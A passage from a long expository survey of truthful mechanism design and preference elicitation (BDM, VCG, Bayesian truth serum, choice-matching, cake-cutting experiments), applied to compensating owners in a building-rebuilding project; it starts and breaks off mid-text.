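The conversion doesn't change the average payment for any report, so an honest report still has the highest average. It removes all the risk from an honest report, but not from a lie. Anyone with a concave utility of money prefers a sure sum to a gamble with the same or a lower average, so honesty is the best choice however risk-averse the agent is. This argument, unlike the one for BDM, doesn't cover people who enjoy risk.

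Dughmi and Peres point out three drawbacks. Money has to flow in both directions, so the car's owner would sometimes pay a dealer who bought nothing. The mechanism must calculate average profits, which can be hard. And if the designer chose the allocation to maximise the total value people place on what they get, that may be the wrong goal when those people dislike risk.

The conversion also takes risk away from the agents, so someone else must bear it. If payments among a group of owners always summed to zero before the conversion, afterwards they would be off by the difference between the total reported value of the outcome and its average. The owners would need an outsider, such as the developer, to cover any shortfall and keep any surplus.

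### Prizes instead of scores

Some agents don't aim for the highest average score. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of students who grade one another's work and care about their own letter grades, not their exact scores. When nobody can check reports directly, peer prediction rewards honesty by comparing each person's report with someone else's. Honesty usually earns the highest score only on average, and only if the other person is honest too.

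Zhang and colleagues call a scheme stochastically dominant truthful if, for every score t, honesty gives an agent at least as high a chance of scoring t or more as any other strategy. Honesty is then best for anyone who prefers a higher score to a lower one, wherever the grade boundaries are set.

Any peer prediction scheme that is truthful on average and has a lowest and a highest possible score can meet this standard by using the score to set the chance of winning a fixed prize. If scores run from 0 to 10, a student who scores 7 gets a 70 per cent chance. Everyone who wants the prize wants the best chance of winning it. This includes Mira, because p² increases with p.

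The lottery also adds noise. If a careful grader always scores 7 and a careless one always scores 5, we can always tell them apart by their scores. But with separate lotteries, there is a 15 per cent chance that only the careless grader wins a prize. Zhang and colleagues reduce this noise by splitting the questions into groups, holding a lottery for each group and averaging the results.

### Why a demolished home has no such price

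In BDM and the appraiser's mechanism, the report can lead to a real sale, so Lena may sell her bicycle and the dealer may end up with the car. Segal-Halevi and colleagues suspect that any truthful mechanism for their problem must sell the object with positive probability. An owner in a rebuilding project can't keep her old apartment or buy it back.

The developer could run BDM before the demolition by drawing a price and buying her out if the price is at least the value she states. If the price is lower, she stays in the project and gets a new apartment, so she would state what her place in the project is worth to her rather than what her old home is worth.

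To learn the value of the old home, the developer would need to give her a real chance of keeping it. Suppose there is some probability q that the project is cancelled, and in that case the developer runs BDM on the old apartments. Otherwise the Minimum Disproportionality mechanism uses the same reports. With ten owners, the mechanism pays an owner 0.81 shekels for each shekel she adds to the value of her old home. Suppose her home is worth 2 million shekels to her, BDM prices are spread evenly between 1 million and 5 million, and nobody may claim more than 5 million. If she overstates by d million, her expected gain in millions is

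(1 − q) × 0.81d − q × d²/8

Her best choice is to claim the full 5 million unless q is above about 52 per cent. Few owners would sign up for a project that was more likely to be cancelled than not.

Another option is Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments, which extend the second-price auction to many items. The mechanism picks the assignment with the highest total reported value and charges each agent for the loss she causes the others by taking part. Honest reporting is then best for every agent, but the mechanism does not take the value of the old homes into account.

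In the two-owner example, owner 1 gets a2 and owner 2 gets a1, which is what each would choose if the other weren't there, so neither pays anything. Owner 2 gets 37.5 less than his fair share. He has no reason to lie about his old home, because no claim about it would change his payment.

Holmstrom (1979), in *Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains*, proved that this limitation is general. If the possible valuations form a convex set, every truthful mechanism that maximises total value pays each agent the total value the others report for what they get, plus an amount that depends only on the others' reports. Her payment could therefore depend on her neighbours' reports of what her old home was worth, but not on her own.

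### Truth, balance and fairness

The payments also have to sum to zero, which causes trouble even in buildings where the old apartments don't matter. Suppose owner 2 values a2 at 400 instead of 325. Giving him a2 and owner 1 a1 yields a total of 650, against 640 for the reverse, so owner 2 gets a2 and pays 40, the amount by which owner 1 values a2 above a1. If this money goes to owner 1, he can raise the payment to 49 by claiming that a2 is worth 299 to him instead of 290. To keep him honest, the mechanism has to give the money to somebody else, and then the payments between the two owners don't sum to zero.

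Klein Elmalem and colleagues cite three works for their claim that no deterministic mechanism is truthful, balanced and fair even without old apartments, but the works prove different results.

Green and Laffont's *On Coalition Incentive Compatibility* (1979) studies public projects that a group can accept or reject. It proves that, for any group size above one, a truthful mechanism that always makes the efficient decision is vulnerable to collusion by groups of that size. Suppose a project costs nothing, but one person loses 3 from it and two others gain 1 each. An efficient mechanism should reject it, but if the two supporters each claim to gain 3, the mechanism accepts it. Neither pays a charge, because the project would have passed without either one of them. Neighbours in a block could easily agree to do this.

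The article mentions balancing payments only in its introduction, where it credits the proof to Hurwicz, Walker and earlier work by Green and Laffont. Other economists usually cite the result in Green and Laffont's book of the same year, *Incentives in Public Decision-Making*. That result rules out mechanisms that are efficient, truthful and balanced, and doesn't mention fairness. *Balanced Ranking Mechanisms* (2016) notes that Green and Laffont were mainly concerned with public goods, and identifies some auctions in which the three properties are compatible.

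Zhou's 1990 article is about assigning n items to n agents without payments. According to *Randomized Strategyproof Mechanisms with Best of Both Worlds Fairness and Efficiency* (2024), Zhou proved that with three or more agents, no mechanism can be truthful, efficient and symmetric (roughly, treating identical agents alike). Without payments, a mechanism can treat two people who want the same item alike only by using a lottery, so the result isn't about deterministic mechanisms with money.

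The closest match is *Randomised Room Assignment-Rent Division* (Dufton and Larson, 2011), which considers friends dividing the rooms and rent of a shared house. An envy-free division always maximises total value, and the payments must add up to the rent. A truthful and envy-free mechanism would therefore also be efficient and balanced, but Green and Laffont's book shows that no mechanism can be truthful, efficient and balanced. Tadenuma and Thomson proved much the same for three or more agents, according to *Envy-free Allocations with Individual Payments* (2026). *Egalitarian-equivalent and strategy-proof mechanisms in homogeneous multi-object allocation problems* (2025) reports that Ohseto (2004) reached a similar conclusion for identical objects and a different idea of fairness, egalitarian-equivalence, which requires some bundle that everyone likes exactly as much as their own.

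None of these results rules out a truthful, balanced mechanism that is proportional but not envy-free. A short argument does.

Suppose three owners each value the penthouse at 90 and the other two new apartments at nothing, and the old apartments are worthless. Each owner's fair share is then 30. To get a fair share, the owner who receives the penthouse can pay at most 60, and the other two must each receive at least 30, so the penthouse owner pays exactly 60 and the others receive exactly 30 each.

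Now suppose Ada values the penthouse at 900 instead of 90. She must still get it and pay 60, because otherwise she would claim 90 when her value is 900, or 900 when her value is 90. The other two still receive 30 each.

Finally, suppose that Ben, one of the other two, values it at 180 instead of 90. If he still doesn't get it, he must still receive 30, because otherwise he could gain by misreporting at one of these two values. But his fair share is now 60, so he gets too little. If he does get it, he can pay at most 120 without falling below his fair share, and Ada's fair share is now 300, so someone still gets less than a fair share.

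The same argument works for any number of owners from two upwards, so no deterministic mechanism is truthful, balanced and proportional.

One way around this is to require only that honesty be best on average, given what the others are likely to report. *Balanced Ranking Mechanisms* describes efficient, balanced mechanisms of this kind by Arrow and by d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet. But if Dana and Noa have the same beliefs about the neighbours, these mechanisms, like truthful ones, can't compensate Dana for her greater loss.

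### Letting chance decide

Dufton and Larson propose a random mechanism. It works out an envy-free division from the reports, then shifts everyone along by a random number of places, so that each person is equally likely to get each room and its rent. Nobody can change their average payoff by lying. But the division is certain to be envy-free only when the random number is zero, which has a probability of 1/n with n people, or 10 per cent in a block with ten owners. Dufton and Larson prove that no mechanism that is truthful in expectation can guarantee envy-freeness with a higher probability.

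Dufton and Larson's mechanism depends on their assumption that agents are risk-neutral. Suppose Pia and Jon share a flat with a large room and a small one. Pia would pay 100 a month more for the large room and Jon would pay 40 more. If Pia gets the large room, any rent difference between 40 and 100 is envy-free, and the mechanism might pick the midpoint, 70.

If Pia is honest, she gains 65 or 35 compared with having the small room at half the rent, depending on the draw. If she claims the large room is worth 160 more to her, the rent difference becomes 100 and she gains 50 either way. Her average gain is the same but carries no risk, so a risk-averse Pia would lie.

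Dufton and Larson's other mechanism for two people doesn't have this problem. It picks one of them at random, sets the rents so that this person is indifferent between the rooms according to their report, and then assigns the rooms by coin toss. If Pia is picked, an honest report guarantees her 50, and if Jon is picked, her report doesn't matter. So she has good reason to be honest if she dislikes risk, and no reason to lie if she doesn't mind it. But the coin gives Jon the large room half the time, even though Pia wants it more.

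Researchers made rapid progress in 2026 on the related problem of dividing many goods without payments. They usually measure fairness by the maximin share, the most an agent could be sure of getting if she divided the goods into one bundle per agent and received the bundle she liked least. With two agents and 20 goods, no deterministic truthful mechanism that hands out all the goods can guarantee both agents more than a tenth of their maximin shares.

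Babaioff, Feige and Manaker Morag (2026), in *Truthful-in-Expectation Mechanisms for MMS Approximation*, use lotteries to guarantee each of n agents 1/(H + 2) of her maximin share in every possible outcome, where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1). The guarantee is about 21 per cent for ten agents and shrinks slowly as the number of agents grows.

Ma, Tao and Wang (2026), in *Truthful-in-Expectation Mechanism with Constant Maximin-Share Guarantee*, guarantee one sixth however many agents there are, which is an improvement for groups of 32 or more. Each agent nominates her n − 1 favourite goods, and her chance of getting a good is

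1/n + (1/n if she nominates it) − (number of others who nominate it)/(n(n − 1))

Suppose three heirs are dividing a car, a piano, a painting and a desk. One heir values them at 60, 20, 12 and 8. She and a second heir each nominate the car and the piano, and the third nominates the car and the painting.

| | Car | Piano | Painting | Desk | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She nominates the car and the piano | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 34.7 |
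| She nominates the car and the painting | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 32.0 |

The other heirs' nominations reduce her chances by amounts she can't affect, and her own nominations raise the average value of what she receives by a third of the value of the goods she nominates. So she does best to nominate the two goods she really likes most.

This argument is only about averages, and the guarantee would still allow her to receive only the desk. Ma and colleagues' mechanism uses the reported values as well as the nominations to decide which goods can come together in a bundle. If she misreports her values but nominates the same goods, her chance of getting each good stays the same, but the possible bundles may change. A risk-averse heir might get a safer set of bundles this way, though a risk-neutral one would gain nothing. Dughmi and Peres would insure her with money, but none is available here.

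These guarantees are also weak in a rebuilding project. There are as many new apartments as owners, so an owner's maximin share is the value she places on her least preferred apartment, and any assignment gives her at least that much.

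## Inferring valuations from other choices

BDM asks Lena to name a price for her bicycle. Researchers often infer a value instead from something else people do, such as choosing between products, accepting an offer or guessing how others will answer. They usually assume that respondents gain nothing by seeming to value a thing highly. Most of these methods fail for an owner in a rebuilding project, because she gains a great deal by seeming to value her property highly.

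### Choosing between products

Conjoint analysis, a standard technique in market research, shows people different versions of a product and asks which they would buy. Suppose Mia answers four questions about music players.

| Option A | Option B | Mia picks | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player for 150 | Buy nothing | A | The player is worth at least 150 to her |
| Player for 190 | Buy nothing | B | The player is worth less than 190 |
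| Player for 150 | Player and speaker for 190 | B | The speaker is worth at least 40 |
| Player for 150 | Player and speaker for 230 | A | The speaker is worth less than 80 |

If we take the middle of each range, the player is worth about 170 to Mia and the speaker about 60. In real studies, researchers ask more questions and fit a statistical model in which each feature changes an option's score and people tend to choose the highest-scoring option. If a speaker adds 1.2 points and each unit of price subtracts 0.02, the speaker is worth 1.2/0.02 = 60.

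Nothing happens to Mia if she answers carelessly, so *An Incentive-Aligned Mechanism for Conjoint Analysis* (Ding, 2007) uses the answers to determine a real purchase. The experimenter infers from Mia's choices that the player with speaker is worth 230 to her, then draws a price as in BDM, say between 0 and 400. She buys at that price if it is 230 or less. If she had exaggerated her liking for speakers, the inferred value might have been 270, and she might have had to pay 260 for something worth 230 to her. Honest choices are a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, which means that each person does best on average by being honest if everyone else is honest.

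The experimenter needs only one real version of the product, even if the questions describe many. It helps if respondents don't know which version is real, for the same reason that owners should value characteristics before they see the plans. If Mia knew that the real player came without a speaker, she could, at no risk, misstate how much she values a speaker.

Ding tested the method on iPod packages and found that it predicted purchases much better than ordinary conjoint analysis. Schramm (2025) combined the results of many such comparisons in *Incentive alignment in conjoint analysis*. His university's summary, OVGU's *A new meta-analysis published in Marketing Letters*, reports a 12 per cent improvement in predictive accuracy, based on 12,980 participants. *Predicting new service adoption with conjoint analysis* (2016) also found an improvement when it compared predictions with what the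 same people had done five months after a service launched.

The improvement comes from the real purchase. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) found that when no money is at stake, indirect methods overestimate what people will pay by more than direct questions do.

Now suppose someone pays Mia 0.1 for every unit by which she raises the inferred value. Under BDM, overstating by d costs her d²/800 on average. The bonus grows in proportion to d and the cost grows with d², so she always gains from a small enough overstatement. Her best choice is to overstate by 40. If the bonus were 0.81 per unit, as it is for an owner in a building of ten, she would do best to overstate past the top of the price range, where further overstatement costs nothing.

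Wüthrich, York and Parkes prove a general result of this kind for expert forecasts in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*. Suppose a city asks climate scientists how likely a flood is before deciding how much to spend on barriers, and some of the scientists have ties to construction companies. The city can pay them for accuracy once it knows whether a flood has happened. But if the decision depends on what they report, no finite budget removes the distortion in their reports, and the distortion grows with the ratio of the experts' stake to the budget. When the city averages the reports, consulting more experts reduces the distortion, because each has less influence. Adding owners to a building increases it, because each owner then keeps more of the gain from overstating the value of her old home.

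Instead of using the form about characteristics, a developer could still ask conjoint questions, in which owners choose between imaginary apartments at different prices. Owners wouldn't have to put a number on airflow, but they could still safely lie about characteristics that none of the new apartments will have, such as gardens, or that all of them will have, such as balconies. The questions would also make a new lie easy, because an owner who chooses as if money mattered half as much to her doubles the computed value of every characteristic. If owner 2 in the two-owner example did this, he would receive 60 instead of 41.25. He would be taking a risk, because he would also seem to care twice as much about which new apartment he got.

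### Offers for private data

A buyer of personal data needs to know how much each seller minds giving it up. Li, Li and colleagues (2012), in *A Theory of Pricing Private Data*, imagine 1,000 voters who have each rated a candidate and each want $10 to reveal their exact rating. A buyer who wants the exact total pays $10,000. If he accepts a total with random noise added, which is within 300 of the true total about 94 per cent of the time, he learns almost nothing about any one voter, so a tenth of a cent each is enough, or $1 in all.

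The seller can't freely set the price for other levels of accuracy. If an answer with a hundredth of the variance of the $1 answer cost more than $100, a buyer could get the $1 answer 100 times and take the average.

A contract specifies what each voter receives for a given loss of privacy. A voter who could write her own contract would ask for more than the loss is worth to her, and Li and colleagues list getting honest valuations among the unsolved problems.

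One way to infer how much people value their privacy is to offer them a menu of contracts. Economists measure the loss of privacy with a number, ε. Changing one person's data can multiply the probability of any published result by at most e^ε, which is about 1.1 if ε is 0.1 and 2.7 if ε is 1. Suppose a company offers two contracts, and the loss of privacy costs a person c dollars per unit of ε.

| Contract | ε | Payment | Her gain |
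|---|---|---|---|
| Light use | 0.1 | $2 | 2 − 0.1c |
| Full use | 1 | $10 | 10 − c |

Her best choice is full use if c is below about 8.9, light use if it is between 8.9 and 20, and neither if it is higher. Her choice therefore places her cost within a range, and more contracts would narrow that range. If c is 5, she gains $5 from full use. If she chose light use to seem more sensitive, she would gain only $1.50. The menu works because people with different costs want different contracts. Dana and Noa have the same preferences over apartments and money, so no menu of these can separate them.

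If people with an embarrassing illness care more about privacy, a person's choice from a menu can reveal something about her health, whether she picks the contract with light use of her data or refuses both contracts. *Take it or Leave it* (Ligett and Roth, 2018) describes an earlier proof by Ghosh and Roth that applies when how much people value privacy can be related to their data in any way at all. In that case, no mechanism can ask people to report how much they value privacy, leave none of them worse off for taking part, and still produce a useful estimate of how common the illness is.

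Ligett and Roth avoid this by making offers instead of asking people for their costs. A surveyor stops people at random and offers each a fixed payment for an answer. Suppose one person in ten has the illness and would accept no less than $80, while everyone else would accept $20. If the surveyor offers $20, only healthy people accept, and the estimated illness rate is zero. At $80 everyone accepts and the estimate is right, but most people receive $60 more than they would have accepted. To get a representative sample, the surveyor has to raise the offer until nearly everyone takes it.

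Ligett and Roth also had to change the usual account of privacy costs. If a person's cost depended only on the privacy guarantee of the whole survey, she would bear it whether or not she took part. She would then accept any payment, even a cent, so her acceptance would not show how much she valued her privacy. In their model, someone who declines bears no cost from the stage that processes the answers.

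A surveyor who knew exactly how costs depended on health, and who could check people's answers, could do better by offering $80 to those who turn out to have the illness and $20 to those who don't. Everyone would accept, so accepting would reveal nothing. Ligett and Roth don't assume that the surveyor knows how costs depend on health.

A fixed offer works even when the respondent wants more money. She can only accept or refuse, so unless she expects a better offer later, she does best to accept whenever the offer exceeds her cost. Ligett and Roth's surveyor never approaches the same person twice, but a developer who needs two-thirds of a particular building's owners has to go back to those who refused. When an owner refuses, the developer can't tell whether she values her home at more than the offer or is waiting for a better one.

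### Scoring answers against other people's

Other methods, like the peer prediction schemes for student graders, need no sale. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, proposed giving high scores to answers that are more common than people collectively predict. Each respondent answers a multiple-choice question and estimates what share of the others will give each answer. The score for an answer is

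log(share who gave it / geometric mean of the predicted shares)

Suppose a survey asks owners whether they would give up 100,000 shekels to have a garden. Those who would do so expect 70 per cent of owners to say yes, and those who wouldn't expect 40 per cent. Each group knows that the other makes a different prediction. The table shows the scores each kind of owner expects.

| | Expected score for "yes" | Expected score for "no" |
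|---|---|---|
| Would give up the money | +0.17 | −0.21 |
| Wouldn't give up the money | −0.22 | +0.28 |

An owner who wants a garden thinks that 70 per cent share her view and that the others underestimate this, so she expects "yes" to be surprisingly common. An owner who doesn't want one expects "no" to be surprisingly common. Both do best by answering honestly, even if one of them thinks she is in the minority.

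If Dana loves her garden and therefore expects more of her neighbours to love theirs than Noa does, a mechanism can attach a bet about the neighbours to Dana's answer. Dana would expect to win the bet and Noa would expect to lose it. This works only when a person can infer something about other people's tastes from her own. Ruth's attachment to a flat across the landing from her mother is no evidence of what the neighbours want.

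Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, tested the method on people paid to exaggerate. Participants said which names and terms they recognised from a list in which a third of the items were invented. Some received a bonus for every item they claimed to recognise, some received payments based on their truth-serum scores, and some received both. The table shows the share of invented items that people claimed to recognise.

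| Bonus per item | Neither payment | Bonus only | Truth serum only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | 20% | 42% | 14% | 14% |
| 25 cents | 24% | 55% | 13% | 16% |

The truth serum cancelled the effect of the bonus, but Weaver and Prelec had deliberately made the truth serum worth more. In the first experiment, a typical participant with both incentives could have earned $4.17 more from the bonus by claiming to know everything. The third of participants with the best truth-serum scores won $25 each, so the truth-serum prize was worth $8.33 on average.

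The participants also had to take the method on trust, since the instructions told them only that an MIT professor had invented it and that honest people score higher. In another experiment, Weaver and Prelec paid people by their scores without any explanation. These participants claimed fewer invented items over time, so they seem to have learned from the payments.

The scores discourage lying only if other people are mostly honest. Weaver and Prelec calculated what the scores would have been in the first group that received only the bonus, where exaggeration was common. People who claimed to know an invented item would have scored 0.23, and people who said they didn't know it would have scored only 0.08.

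The truth serum also worked for a question about a public good. Weaver and Prelec asked groups to vote on whether everyone in the study should donate $4 to an arts agency. In favour were 44 per cent when the vote was binding and 76 per cent when it was hypothetical. When the hypothetical vote used the truth serum, 47 per cent were in favour. However, Lehmann (2024) reviewed the evidence on this family of methods, found it limited and generally weak, and suggested that simpler methods would be easier to test.

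The payments would have to be very large to discourage an owner from exaggerating. In the garden example, an owner who falsely answers "yes" expects to lose half a point. If that answer raised her compensation by 100,000 shekels, each point would have to be worth at least 200,000 shekels. An honest owner who answered "no" would then lose about 42,000 shekels if 70 per cent of the others wanted a garden. Wüthrich and colleagues know of no model in this literature that allows for respondents with a stake in the result.

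### Sharing the results of people who answer alike

Cvitanić, Prelec and colleagues (2019), in *Honesty via Choice-Matching*, propose a rule that is easier to explain. Each respondent answers a multiple-choice question and then does a second task that earns money, such as predicting how others will answer. Her payment is

λ × (her own result on the task) + (1 − λ) × (average result of the others who gave her answer)

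where λ is a weight between 0 and 1. If she lies, part of her payment depends on people whose predictions she thinks are worse than her own. In the garden example, she expects those who gave the other answer to lose 0.18 points more than she does, if the score is minus the sum of the squared errors. With λ at one half, lying therefore costs her 0.09 points on average.

The second task can also be a real purchase. Cvitanić and colleagues suggest this for goods that a researcher can't sell, which would include a demolished garden. Suppose a developer asks owners whether their old garden was worth a lot or a little to them, and also runs BDM for a place on a nearby allotment, with a random price between 0 and 10,000 shekels. Noa would pay up to 2,000 for the allotment, and the owners who loved their gardens would pay up to 8,000. If Noa claims that she loved hers, there is a one-in-two chance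 that the developer will replace her bid with a bid from one of those owners. She might then have to pay 7,000 for something worth 2,000 to her.

On average, the false claim costs Noa 900 shekels, which is enough to discourage a careless answer in a survey. But if the claim added 100,000 shekels to the computed value of her old home in a building of ten, it would earn her 81,000.

The method also needs many respondents. The rule pays a respondent only if the others have chosen every possible answer at least once, so that people cannot influence whether they are paid. Cvitanić and colleagues' conditions require at least two more respondents than answers, so ten owners could choose between at most eight ranges of value. Even if every range were equally likely to be chosen, the chance that the other nine owners would include all eight in their answers is about 1 per cent. With two ranges the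 chance is more than 99 per cent, but the answers would reveal very little about the value of anyone's home.

When compensation rises with the answer, this condition also makes it an equilibrium for every owner to claim the highest range. If all the other owners do so, the matching rule pays an owner nothing whatever she answers. An honest lower answer would only reduce her compensation, so she claims the highest range too, however large the payments for matching would have been.

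Cerroni, Derbyshire and colleagues (2023), in *A Choice Matching Approach for Discrete Choice Analysis*, tested choice-matching on consumers who chose between ready meals that varied in price, salt, saturated fat and the use of antibiotics. These consumers had only the usual reasons to exaggerate in a hypothetical survey. Choice-matching made the estimated values more precise, but not necessarily more accurate.

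### Asking what others would pay

In *An Inferred Valuation Method*, Lusk and Norwood (2009) ask people to predict what others would pay for a good cause and use the prediction as the estimate. They reason that people enjoy saying that they would pay for a good cause themselves. Someone who would give 20 a year to protect a wetland may say 35 because it makes her feel generous, but she gets no such pleasure from saying that other people would give 35. Lusk and Norwood support the method with a theoretical model and a laboratory experiment.

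The method removes the pleasure of sounding generous, but not a financial motive to overstate. If an owner's compensation depended on her estimate of what other people would pay for a garden like hers, she would overstate that estimate.

Her neighbours could estimate the value of her old home, but they would want to understate it, because in a building of ten each neighbour loses 9 shekels for every 100 added to the estimate. Their incentive is weaker than hers, but they also know less about how much she liked living there. A prediction of what people in general would pay leaves out whatever made the home special to her.

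### People who have not worked out their values

All these methods assume that people know what things are worth to them. Camara, Immorlica and Lucier (2025), in *Eliciting Informed Preferences*, study people who would have to spend time or money to find out, such as consumers asked about a product that isn't on sale yet. They show that BDM can then mislead a researcher so badly that asking no one would have been better.

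In their example, a product is worth 1 to half of the population and 0 to the rest. Everyone can try a free demonstration, which has an even chance of impressing everybody and otherwise impresses only the people who would benefit from the product. Nobody knows which kind of demonstration they have seen, and finding out for certain costs more than 1, the most the product could be worth. A person who is impressed has a two-in-three chance of benefiting, so she states 0.67 in BDM. A person who isn't impressed states 0. If the demonstration impresses everybody, the average answer is 0.67, and if it doesn't, the average is 0.33. The true average is 0.5 in both cases.

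The errors don't cancel out because everyone makes them in the same direction. Camara and colleagues solve this by paying people to predict each other's answers. Before stating a value in BDM, each person predicts the average of the values that the others will state, and earns more the more accurate the prediction is.

Suppose a software upgrade is equally likely to be good or poor. If it is good, half of its users gain 2 and the rest gain nothing, an average of 1. If it is poor, half gain 1 and half lose 1, an average of 0. A user who expects the others to find out their values needs to know whether the average will be 1 or 0. She can work this out from her own value, because only a good upgrade is worth 2 or 0 to anyone. If the prize for accuracy is large enough, she tries the upgrade properly and then states its true value to her in BDM.

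There is also a bad equilibrium, in which nobody tries the upgrade, everyone states 0.5 and everyone correctly predicts an average of 0.5. The researcher learns nothing, but does no worse than by guessing from what people already believed. Camara and colleagues prove that their method can do at least this well in any equilibrium, and that it finds the true average in the best one. These guarantees hold only as the number of participants grows, and the payments for accuracy must also grow without limit.

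They also prove that no mechanism can offer even the weaker guarantee for some other quantities, such as the number of people who would buy at a given price. For example, if everybody values a product at 0.5, nobody will buy it for 0.7, but if half value it at 1 and half at 0, half will buy it. The average value is the same in both cases, and people who haven't worked out their own values may give the same answers.

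Owners in a rebuilding project often have to value things that they haven't experienced. Someone who has always lived on the second floor may not know how she would feel about living on the fifteenth. Betting could encourage her to spend an afternoon at a friend's apartment in a tower. But a block has too few owners for their mistakes to average out, and the Minimum Disproportionality mechanism requires each owner's values. Betting also wouldn't make her honest about her old home, whose value she already knows.

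## Laboratory experiments on misreporting

Outside the laboratory, nobody can check whether an owner exaggerates, because only she knows what her home is worth to her. Experimenters avoid this problem by assigning the values themselves. They tell a subject that a mug is worth $7 and promise to buy it from her at that price. If she then says she won't sell it for less than $9, they know she has overstated its value by $2.

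If subjects behaved as the theory assumes, they would tell every lie that benefits them without risk and avoid any lie that can only hurt them. Subjects who avoid all risk would also tell the truth whenever a lie might hurt them.

### Lies that cost nothing

*Mechanism Design with Moral Bidders* (2021) describes an experiment in which a subject rolls a die in private and earns more for reporting a higher number. Nobody can catch an individual liar, but honest reports would average 3.5, so the average shows how much people lie. In a meta-analysis of such experiments, Abeler and colleagues found that subjects collect only about a quarter of what they could gain by lying. At $1 a point, they would earn about $4.10 on average, compared with $3.50 if everyone were honest and $6 if everyone claimed a six.

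People therefore often pass up lies they could safely tell. Even the participants whom Weaver and Prelec paid to exaggerate claimed to recognise only about half of the invented items. But the stakes were a few dollars, and in the die experiment lying hurt only the experimenter. An owner might gain a hundred thousand shekels, and if she suspects that her neighbours are exaggerating, she may see her own exaggeration as self-defence.

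### Cutting cakes for money

Lying is riskier in cake-cutting. In *Fair Cake-Cutting in Practice*, Kyropoulou, Ortega and Segal-Halevi (2018) had 133 people at the University of Essex, mostly undergraduates, divide cakes with computer players. The computers always cut honestly, but the subjects didn't know this. In a second experiment in 2019, 114 people in Mannheim and Heidelberg divided cakes with one another.

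Each subject saw the cake as a line on a screen, 600 pixels long, with the parts she valued marked in green. The whole cake was worth 120 points to her, and she earned more money for more points, up to 29 pounds or euros. She divided each cake seven times with the same partners. In the first five rounds she didn't know which parts they valued, and in the last two she could see them on the screen.

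Cutters in "I cut, you choose" read in their instructions that two pieces worth 60 points each would guarantee them 60, and that any other cut might earn them more or less. At least half of the cutters at Essex still chose a different cut in the first round. Across all rounds, subjects departed from honest play at least 40 per cent of the time under every procedure, and up to 85 per cent under some. Honest cuts consistently outnumbered dishonest ones only under the Selfridge-Conway procedure, in which three people cut, trim and choose in turn.

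The table gives the average points of honest subjects and manipulators. Under "cut middle", both people cut and the cake is split halfway between their cuts. Under the last diminisher, one person cuts a piece, the others may trim it in turn, and the last person to cut it takes it. Even-Paz splits four people into two pairs, and each pair divides one part of the cake.

| Procedure | People | Honest, against computers | Manipulators, against computers | Honest, against people | Manipulators, against people |
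|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I cut, you choose | 2 | 60 | 86 | 98 | 88 |
| Cut middle | 2 | 90 | 80 | 73 | 69 |
| Moving knife | 2 | – | – | 84 | 82 |
| Moving knife | 3 | 40 | 52 | 75 | 77 |
| Last diminisher | 3 | 40 | 42 | 79 | 68 |
| Selfridge-Conway | 3 | 40 | 49 | 53 | 51 |
| Moving knife | 4 | 30 | 19 | – | – |
| Last diminisher | 4 | 30 | 45 | – | – |
| Even-Paz | 4 | 32 | 22 | – | – |

When subjects played against a computer, their gain from lying depended on its preferences, which the experimenters had set so that the right lie would earn many points. In "I cut, you choose", an honest subject cut at pixel 120 and got 60 points. The computer's preferences mostly favoured the right-hand end, and it took the right piece whenever the cut was left of about pixel 480. A subject who cut at 450 kept everything she valued and got 120 points. If she had cut at 500, the computer would have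 taken the left piece and she would have got nothing.

In the next procedure at Essex, always cut middle, the computer cut at pixel 220 and an honest subject cut at 300. The cake was then split at 260, halfway between the two cuts, which gave her 90 points. She would have earned 120 by cutting at 240 and only 80 by cutting at 340. Kyropoulou and colleagues observed that subjects kept cutting a little further to the right, which had worked before but now earned them fewer points.

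Against human opponents, manipulators did significantly worse under three procedures and significantly better under none. The 98 points for honest play in "I cut, you choose" are partly due to half of the subjects only having to choose a piece, which gave them no reason to lie.

At Essex, 19 per cent of manipulations earned less than the guaranteed amount with two people, 32 per cent with three and 56 per cent with four. Subjects saw these results after every round, yet the odds of an honest cut fell by about 10 per cent a round against computers and 7 per cent against people.

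Many subjects also made cuts that could only hurt them. If a cutter sees her partner take the right-hand piece, she knows that he would also take it if she cut further left, leaving her with a smaller piece. Between 70 and 76 per cent of cutters made such a cut or its mirror image at least once.

"I cut, you choose" is risk-avoiding truthful (RAT), so an agent who refused every risk would always have cut honestly. Most of these subjects clearly accepted some risk. But a dishonest cut in the first round also let a subject learn about a partner they would face six more times, and an agent who cares about later rounds may accept a loss now for that information. In the last two rounds, subjects knew their partners' preferences, whereas RAT assumes they don't.

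### Lies that are easy to see

Ortega and Segal-Halevi (2019), in *Obvious Manipulations in Cake-Cutting*, used the Essex data to test the idea that people tell a lie when its best or worst result is better than the corresponding result of honesty. Subjects were honest in 44 per cent of cases under procedures without such obvious lies and in 31 per cent under procedures with them.

In theory, the last diminisher is obviously manipulable because the people who trim can see the earlier cut. Suppose the first person cuts at the middle of the cake, and the second would honestly trim the piece back to the first fifth. He can instead trim off a sliver, take almost half the cake and get everything he wants. In the experimenters' version of the moving knife, everyone cuts at the same time, so nobody can do this. Subjects manipulated the moving knife less often than the last diminisher, by 29 percentage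 points with three people and 16 points with four.

However, the subjects at Essex always made the first cut and never saw anyone else's cut, so only the computer players could tell the obvious lie. The obviousness of that lie therefore can't explain why subjects treated the two procedures so differently, although the cakes or the descriptions might.

The Even-Paz procedure also has no obvious lies, and subjects manipulated it 35 percentage points less often than the last diminisher procedure. But this depends on how we measure honesty. In an appendix, Kyropoulou and colleagues show that about half of the plays look honest judged by the points subjects received, but only about a tenth judged by where they cut.

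Selfridge-Conway is a puzzle for the theory. An honest first cutter gets at most two-thirds of the cake, while one who lies could get nearly all of it, so the lie is obvious. Yet subjects were about as honest as under procedures with no obvious lies. At Essex the experimenters labelled the procedure "Super Fair" on the screen, which may have encouraged honesty, but subjects still played it more honestly than most other procedures when it was renamed "Double Knife". Kyropoulou and colleagues suggest that people find simple procedures easier to manipulate, and Selfridge-Conway is hard to follow.

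### Knowing more about the others

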